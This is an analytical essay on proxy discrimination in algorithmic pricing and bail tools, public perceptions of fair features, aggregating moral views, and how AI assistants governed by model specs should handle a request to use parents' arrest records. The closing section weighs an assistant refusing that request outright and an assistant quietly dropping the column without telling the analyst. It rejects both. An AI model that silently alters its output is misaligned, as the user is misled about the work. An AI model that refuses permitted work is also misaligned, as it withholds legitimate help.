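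*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that the usual statistics for this test are wrong. The usual formula assumes that prices contain random noise, but a pricing algorithm gives the same customer the same quote every time. The formula also treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. On quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the usual formula flagged none for using proxies. The corrected formula found a statistically significant shift for all 34, and for 16 the shift was also large enough to matter. In a separate test, every insurer charged $34 to $158 a year more in minority zip codes than in white ones with comparable risk. Huang and Hooker present these results as an illustration rather than a verdict on any company, because the data describe zip codes, not individual customers.

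The audit can end in a pass, a fail or insufficient information. To pass, a company has to show that any gap is within an agreed tolerance. This is better than clearing a company whenever a test finds no problem, because a test with a small enough sample will almost never find one.

But even the corrected test on prices would miss the leak in the invented court. The deletion model's output depends only on the missed date, so the weight on that date is 23.8 points whether or not the auditor adds the parent's arrest. The auditor can detect the leak only by comparing the model's scores with what defendants did, so a regulator who wants to find it should ask for outcomes as well as scores.

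Outcomes are hard to measure for defendants the court has jailed. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, ask whether a bail tool treats equally risky Black and white defendants differently, which requires estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Because New York's courts assign judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others, researchers can use the most lenient judges' cases to estimate what would happen if everyone were released.

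The auditor also needs to know whose parents have an arrest record. Companies often don't record race, so auditors infer it from names and addresses. Huang and Hooker note that errors in these inferences bias the estimated gap. Guesses about parents' arrests would presumably be less accurate, so a court would be very hard to audit if it deleted the feature from its files as well as its model.

Other tests look inside the model. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes algorithms that find proxies in a trained model and remove them. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson look for a part of the model that both correlates closely with the protected trait and influences the result. This can catch several harmless-looking features that together act as a proxy. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) compares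 how much each feature contributes to the predictions for similar people in two groups. Correcting the features responsible for the differences made models fairer on synthetic data and eight real datasets, but slightly reduced their performance.

Someone still has to decide how much a variable may act as a proxy for an unchosen feature. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers develop caps on a variable's proxy power as courts learn more about proxy power. The paper would leave it to plaintiffs to propose a less discriminatory model, provided they can get the data to test one.

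### Models that read text

When a caseworker's AI assistant reads free text, developers can't remove a feature by deleting a column of data. The father's arrest may appear in one sentence of a long file, and other sentences may hint at it by mentioning prison visits or a childhood spent with grandparents. The assistant may also give different answers to the same file, so formulas that assume a fixed output don't apply.

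An auditor can still change one fact at a time. She could take real case files, replace the sentence about the father's arrest with one saying that he has no record, and run each version 100 times. If the assistant recommends detention 40 times with the arrest and 20 times without it, the arrest almost certainly affects the recommendation. She should also change an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather on the day of the hearing, to see how much the recommendations vary when they shouldn't. Asking the assistant whether it considered the father's arrest is a much weaker test, because its explanation may leave out something that influenced its recommendation.

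She could test for proxies by removing every mention of the father's record and having a second model guess from what remains whether he has one. In the invented court, always guessing "no record" would be right 60% of the time. If the second model is right 85% of the time, what remains still contains proxies for the record.

The court could then run each file through the assistant twice, once with a statement that a parent has an arrest record and once with a statement that neither parent does, and average the two risk estimates with weights of 40% and 60%. Stating the fact openly should make the estimates depend less on the hints, for the same reason that including the parent's arrest in a regression stops the missed date from acting as a proxy for it. This might fail if the assistant gives little weight to a statement that conflicts with the rest of the file, so the auditor would have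 to check the combined estimates against what defendants did.

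## Whose view should an AI system follow when people and theories disagree?

Someone has to decide which features a developer should limit. Philosophers disagree about whether the invented court may jail the 200 defendants in its second row, and ordinary people disagree about many of the facts that risk tools use.

### What people think is fair to use

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. The participants were 196 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and a group of 380 that roughly matched the US census. They read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide who gets bail. For each kind of information, they saw an example question and rated from 1 to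 7 how much they agreed that using the information was fair. In this table, which covers the online workers, ratings of 5 to 7 count as fair and 1 to 3 as unfair.

| Feature | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
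| Safety of the neighborhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% |

People in the census-matched sample ranked the features similarly, but they agreed with one another less and were more likely to call a feature fair.

Two thirds of the online workers objected to using the criminal history of family and friends. The example question was "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" People partly choose their friends, so a question about fathers might have drawn more objections. But lack of choice can't be the whole explanation, because the workers objected slightly more to school records, and grades depend partly on how hard someone worked.

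The researchers also asked about eight properties that might explain these judgments, such as whether a feature was relevant, private or voluntary. They called a feature voluntary if a person can change it "by making a choice or decision". By that definition, having missed a court date last year is involuntary even for someone who chose to miss it, and living in a dangerous neighborhood may be voluntary even for someone born there. Participants also disagreed about which features were voluntary. Agreement was below 0.5 for all ten features, on a scale from 0 (completely scattered answers) to 1 (identical answers).

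People who saw a feature as more voluntary were only a little more likely to call it fair. Each extra point on the seven-point voluntariness scale was associated with 1.18 times the odds of calling the feature fair, compared with 2.47 times for each extra point of relevance. Moving from the bottom of the voluntariness scale to the top would multiply the odds by 1.18⁶, or about 2.7, slightly more than one point of relevance would. Because the question was about changing a feature, this result doesn't measure how much people care whether someone chose it.

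Grgić-Hlača and colleagues predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments from the eight ratings, using a single formula for everyone. They conclude that people mostly weigh the properties in the same way but disagree about which features have them. If so, better data might settle some of the disagreement, for instance by showing whether a feature causes missed hearings.

That seems too hopeful. Participants rated whether a feature was "relevant for making this decision", which is close to a moral judgment. Someone who thinks a man shouldn't answer for his father may call the father's record irrelevant while accepting that it predicts missed hearings, and no data would change her mind. The researchers ran a separate survey that never mentioned fairness, to check whether asking about it altered the other ratings. The difference was small, but people can have a moral view in mind without being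 asked about fairness.

### People make up for bad luck, but not for its effect on choices

Someone may object to counting a parent's arrest directly but not to counting its indirect effect through missed court dates. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) tested a similar distinction in experiments with about 9,000 Americans.

Workers searched the internet for people's email addresses, and a lottery set their pay at 50 cents or 10 cents per task. Workers who knew they would earn 50 cents completed 16.8 tasks on average, and those who knew they would earn 10 cents completed 5.0. In the main experiment, 653 other people each considered a pair of workers, one on each rate, and divided the pair's earnings between the two in several scenarios. For about half of these judges, the workers had learned their rates only after finishing, so the lottery couldn't have affected how hard they worked. For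 the rest, the workers had known their rates from the start. Both groups of judges saw the same numbers of completed tasks.

If the judges had left the money alone, the low-paid worker would have kept an average of 31.9% of it. They gave him 44.1% when the workers hadn't known their rates and 43.6% when they had. So they made up for some of his bad luck in the lottery but gave him nothing extra for the discouragement of knowing his rate was low. The sample was large enough to rule out an extra payment of more than 0.8 percentage points.

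The judges understood the effect of pay on effort. They guessed that the higher rate led people to complete about 3.5 times as many tasks, and the true figure was 3.3. Reminding other judges of this effect just before they divided the money made no difference, but learning what a particular worker would have done changed judges' decisions. They gave the low-paid worker 9.7 percentage points more, nearly double the share, when Andre told them that the worker would have matched the other worker at the higher rate than when they learned that he would have done no more than he did.

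Even then, people disagreed. Suppose a high-paid worker completes 35 tasks, and a low-paid worker completes 15 but would have completed 35 at the higher rate. Together they earned $19. Andre estimates that Americans hold four views about such cases.

| View | Estimated share of people | What the low-paid worker should get |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for what each worker actually did | 40% | $5.70 |
| Pay for what each would have done in equal circumstances | 28% | $9.50 |
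| Leave the earnings as they are | 16% | $1.50 |
| Always split the money equally | 15% | $9.50 |

The second view is close to Roemer's. But people who hold it seem to apply it only when they know what the worker would have done, and a court never knows that about a defendant. On the assumptions used earlier, 133 of the invented court's 200 defendants with both an arrested parent and a missed date would have kept the date if police had never arrested the parent, but the files don't show which 133. If people judged defendants as they judged these workers, most people would hold the missed date against all 200 but still object to an extra ten points for the parent's arrest. Averaging out the parent's arrest has roughly that result.

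Dividing a few dollars between strangers has much lower stakes than sending someone to jail, but people gave similar answers about more serious cases. In one story, a Black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion that racial discrimination has put out of reach. Of the respondents, 81% thought the circumstances were unfair, but 96% thought the unequal outcome was fair. For a story about someone who grew up in poverty and made little effort, the figures were 73% and 82%.

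Dong, Huang and Lien (2022), in *They Never Had a Chance*, found more sympathy in an experiment with over 2,000 people. Each pair of workers competed on a quiz they had studied for, and the one with more correct answers received $6 while the other got nothing. In some pairs, one worker's study materials left out information the quiz required, and in others one worker could answer only some of the questions. People who could redistribute the $6 divided it more equally in these cases than when both workers had the same opportunities, though less equally than when luck alone decided who got the money.

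The difference probably arises because Andre's low-paid worker decided to do less, while the loser here may have tried as hard as the winner. People might similarly excuse the defendant whose family lost its car more readily than the one who stayed home on principle. The 149 people who compared arrest records in the effort-aware study had no such explanations.

Dong and colleagues let some participants learn whether the two workers had had equal opportunities, but only if they first completed a tedious number-checking task. About half declined, and they divided the money in much the same way as those who did the task. A caseworker with 40 files to read may be just as reluctant to look for this information. An AI system could look for it in every file, however tedious the work, although the file often won't contain it.

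### Training a system on human judgments

If an AI system should follow people's views, a developer could try to learn them from examples. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes one way to do this. Researchers write down many moral dilemmas as lists of features that could matter, such as how many people an action would harm and who was at fault. They ask people which action is right in each dilemma, then train a model to predict the answers in new cases. For bail, the list might include the length of the detention, the defendant's risk and whether he chose the facts used to estimate that risk.

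When people disagree, the developer could adopt the values of one person or group, or keep only the values that everyone shares. The developer could also build a model of each person's values and combine the models' judgments by vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that such a system might make better judgments than any of the people it learned from, because individuals' odd mistakes tend to cancel out. But voting wouldn't remove mistakes that most people share. If Andre's judges were wrong to ignore how low pay discourages work, asking another 9,000 people would measure that mistaken view more precisely without correcting it.

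The method can also leave out what people deserve, which many people care about. Conitzer and colleagues point out that most AI research judges actions only by their results. Game theorists, for instance, often represent a decision as a tree, in which each branch is a possible action and each tip shows how well off everyone ends up. Such a tree could show that jailing the 200 prevents 40 missed hearings, but not whether any of those people deserved it. The researchers would therefore leave room to record what each person deserves. If that depends on earlier moves within the tree, such as betraying someone who trusted him, the tree may already capture it. A crime committed before the tree begins has to be added separately, and so would a court date missed last year.

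Designing an AI system to account for desert doesn't settle which facts should affect what a person deserves. A programmer could count the parent's arrest against the defendant as easily as the defendant's own missed court date. If the programmer leaves this choice to training data made up of people's answers, the result will depend on how the researchers worded their questions. People often respond differently to two descriptions of the same dilemma. "Should the court consider family background?" will probably get more support than "Should the court jail him because police once arrested his father?" A system that copies people's answers will copy this inconsistency unless its developers decide which wording to trust.

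Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want to correct people's judgments before using them. Their test case is who should get a donated kidney, which a surgeon may have to decide in a few minutes at three in the morning. They would survey people about which features matter, then use AI to predict what people would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial. They aim to help people apply their own standards, since even biased people usually agree that moral judgments shouldn't be based on bias.

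The kidney case also shows how experts and the public can disagree about unchosen features. Most kidney exchanges consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. Many people the researchers surveyed also wanted them to consider a patient's dependents, any record of violent crime, and whether misbehavior caused the disease. So the exchanges use age, which nobody chooses, and leave out conduct that many people would count against a patient. Experts and the public could still disagree about this even if both were fully informed.

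It is also hard to say what counts as informing someone. A resident of the invented court's county might approve of using parents' arrests after learning that they predict missed hearings, then change her mind after learning that 160 of the 200 would have come to court. Andre's judges became more generous once they knew what a worker would have done, but nobody can tell a resident what a defendant would have done. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg could ask the AI to predict what she would think if she knew, but the county would then be following an opinion that nobody has ever held and that depends on an unchecked fact.

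### How should the votes be counted?

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that developers can't avoid moral theory by asking the public. Someone still has to decide whose opinions to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each of these is a moral choice.

Andre's estimates show how much the last choice can matter. Suppose a system must decide how much of the $19 to give the low-paid worker, and its developers want to respect the four views in proportion to their support.

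- If the amount with the most supporters wins, he gets $9.50. The 28% who would pay for what he would have done and the 15% who always split equally both favor it.
- If the winner is the amount that would beat every other in a two-way vote, he gets $5.70, assuming that people prefer amounts closer to their own. The 16% who would have left him with $1.50 would rather give him $5.70 than $9.50, which makes a majority of 56%.
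- If the system takes the average, he gets about $6.67, which no one in the example thinks is fair.

The developers would have the same survey data in each case. Baum and Slavkovik make a similar point about a content moderator deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Protecting children counts in favor of removing it, while its historical importance and its place in the public domain count in favor of keeping it. Under a rule that an action needs at least two considerations in its favor, the photograph stays. Under a rule that a single consideration against an action rules it out, the moderator may neither remove nor keep it. The second rule works like a side constraint, and a developer who picked the first because it was simpler would have rejected side constraints without discussing them.

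Deciding whose opinions to include is just as hard. In the invented court, 40% of defendants have a parent who has been arrested, but the share among all county residents is presumably much lower. If everyone votes, people who will never face the penalty can easily outvote those who might. Letting only defendants vote would leave out the victims and witnesses who turn up to a hearing that doesn't happen. A county could require a majority in both groups, but then it would have to decide what happens when they disagree.

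Baum and Slavkovik worry that learning from the public hides moral choices inside a trained model. This is a good reason to publish the counting rule, but not to stop asking people. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that the public pays for public hospitals and so has some right to have its values represented in them. The same goes for courts. Residents can also vote out a county council that uses a rule they dislike, which they can't do to a software company. But a vote doesn't prove that a rule is just. If 70% of residents approved of jailing people for their parents' arrests, the 200 would have the same complaint as before.

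### Weighing the theories

Instead of combining people's opinions, a system could combine moral theories according to how likely each is to be right. Baum and Slavkovik give a formula for this, modeled on the way people calculate the expected value of a gamble:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c).

Here a is an action, c is one way the facts might be, and v is a moral view. The value of the action under that view is v(a, c) if the facts are c, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that the facts are c and the view is right. The sum runs over every combination of facts and views.

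Suppose a county official must decide about the 200 defendants and is sure of the facts but not of the ethics. She thinks there is a 45% chance that consequentialism is right, a 35% chance that luck egalitarianism is, and a 20% chance that the right view is a desert-based one that treats jail before trial as punishment. She measures value in missed hearings. The consequentialist value, +10, is the court's own figure for its net gain, and the other two values are her guesses.

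| View | Probability | Value of jailing the 200 instead of releasing them | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 45% | +10 | +4.5 |
| Luck egalitarianism | 35% | −6 | −2.1 |
| Desert | 20% | −8 | −1.6 |
| Total | | | +0.8 |

The total is positive, so she should jail them. But if her guess for luck egalitarianism were −10 instead of −6, the total would be −0.6 and she should release them. She couldn't find the right number in Cohen's or Arneson's work, because luck egalitarians say that jailing the 200 is unfair but not how many missed hearings would outweigh the unfairness.

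A side constraint is even harder to include, because no number naturally represents a limit that no gain can outweigh. She could use a very large one, such as −1,000. But if she then became 99% sure of consequentialism and gave the side constraint only a 1% chance, the total would be 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and a view she considered almost certainly false would determine her choice.

She could avoid these numbers by following the view she thinks is most likely, which is consequentialism, and jailing the 200. Or she could give each view votes in proportion to its probability, in which case release wins by 55% to 45%. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake on each view, so a theory on which jail is slightly better would count as much as an equally probable one on which it is a grave wrong.

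Here she may be able to decide without settling any of this, because she should be less sure of the facts. The +10 assumes that a detention is 0.15 times as bad as a missed hearing. If 0.25 is equally likely, the consequentialist value averages zero, because it would be −10 at that ratio. The other two views both count against jail, so she should release the 200 whatever numbers she gives those views. Survey evidence on how people rate time in jail suggests that even 0.25 is far too low. People who disagree about moral theory could therefore agree about these defendants, though they might disagree again if the model predicted murder.

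### What developers tell their language models

A general AI assistant can face these questions in an ordinary request. An analyst might upload the court's 1,000 records and ask for a scoring rule, or an employer might ask for a ranking of 40 job applicants whose letters mention their families. The developer usually can't foresee the request, so the assistant has to rely on general guidance.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI bases its guidance for AI models on five values. The company wants its models to serve what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

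Fairness is not one of the five new headings, although the February 2025 Spec had a rule called "Uphold fairness" (listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The new headings probably don't reflect a major change, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Predicting from a parent's arrest is a hard case because it is usually legal and may be accurate, but many people still object to it.

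The Spec uses a chain of command to resolve conflicts between instructions. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it wants models to follow the Spec and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. The company says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

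This is a reasonable worry about a company whose models serve people with very different values. But the 200 defendants, who might go to jail, have no place in the chain of command. The county is the customer, the analyst is the user, and the defendants give the assistant no instructions, so they have to rely on the parts of the Spec about harm and care. Professional norms could help them. The publisher of the Public Safety Assessment says that a release matrix should never include detention, so an assistant that knew this norm would have a reason to question the analyst's plan before looking at the column about parents.

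Anthropic's guidance, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), notes that the company has some models for specialized uses that don't fully fit the document. A county that buys a specialized risk tool should therefore ask which rules the tool's developers trained it to follow, instead of assuming that it follows the general assistant's rules.

Models also don't always follow these documents. In an earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes tests of whether models follow their developers' specifications, in which one model judges another's answers. Such a test can catch a model breaking a rule, but if the rules don't settle how to treat a parent's arrest, a model that counts it against people and a model that refuses to use it could both pass.

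A county or employer would therefore have to test for the feature itself by changing one fact at a time. Suppose an applicant usually ranks 12th when her letter mentions her father's time in prison and 9th when it doesn't. If the employer interviews only the top ten, the assistant is penalizing her for her father's imprisonment. The employer should also shuffle the applications each time, in case the assistant favors whichever it reads first.

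Testing a scoring rule is much easier, because anyone can read it. If the analyst's formula adds ten points for a parent's arrest, the county can see those points and debate or remove them. The formula applies to every defendant in the same way until someone changes it. So when a decision affects many people, it is safer to ask an assistant to write a rule than to judge each person. The analyst should still check the rule for proxies, which are harder to see.

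### Refuse, comply or flag?

Suppose the analyst asks for the most accurate formula that the court's records allow. An assistant that simply complies will produce the full model, and at the 15% threshold the court will jail the 200. The analyst may never have thought about whether parents' arrests, which were just a column in the data, should count. If hundreds of counties make similar requests, courts across the country could end up using the feature without anyone having decided that they should.

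If the assistant refuses, the analyst can fit a two-feature model himself in a few minutes, without hearing what is wrong with it. A general policy of refusing would also do harm elsewhere. Doctors need family history to decide whom to screen for cancer, and a public defender might want to know whether a parent's arrest predicts who needs a ride to court. Even in the bail court, a county with a 12% threshold would release 500 more people if its model included parents' arrests.

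The assistant might also quietly leave the column out, which seems worse than refusing. The analyst would believe he had the most accurate formula when he didn't. The missed court date would gain 3.8 points as a proxy for the omitted column, and nobody would know to look for it. The assistant would also replace the county's moral view with its own without telling anyone, which is close to what OpenAI says it wants to avoid.

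Flagging the feature avoids most of these problems. The assistant could write the formula and explain that the parent's arrest changes the decision for 200 people with clean records, 160 of whom would have come to court. It could add that the feature raises the AUC from 0.656 to 0.694, and offer a second version that averages the feature out. The county could then choose knowing what was involved. This approach works when reasonable people disagree because the assistant doesn't need to know who is right. It also serves human agency, one of OpenAI's five values, better than saying nothing.

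If the assistant warned about every unchosen feature, including age in a cancer screening rule, users would soon learn to skip the warnings. It would do better to flag a feature when it changes the decision about someone for the worse. Whether it does depends on the decision threshold, so the assistant should ask what the threshold is. If the assistant is working through a long task on its own, no one may read a comment it leaves in the code, so it should stop and ask a person.

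Flagging is also too weak for some requests and unnecessary for others. If an American health insurer asks for a pricing formula that uses relatives' illnesses, the assistant should decline to include them because Congress has prohibited it. A clinic that wants family history in its screening rule doesn't need a warning that patients didn't choose their relatives, though it might want to know that the records are less complete for Black patients.

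The hardest case is when the analyst reads the warning and still asks for the full model. He is the user, the request is probably legal, and he has been told what it involves. But he may have no authority to decide whom the county jails. The assistant could reasonably ask whether the judges or the county council have approved using parents' arrests, as a careful human consultant would. If they have, the remaining disagreement is about whether any approval could justify using them.
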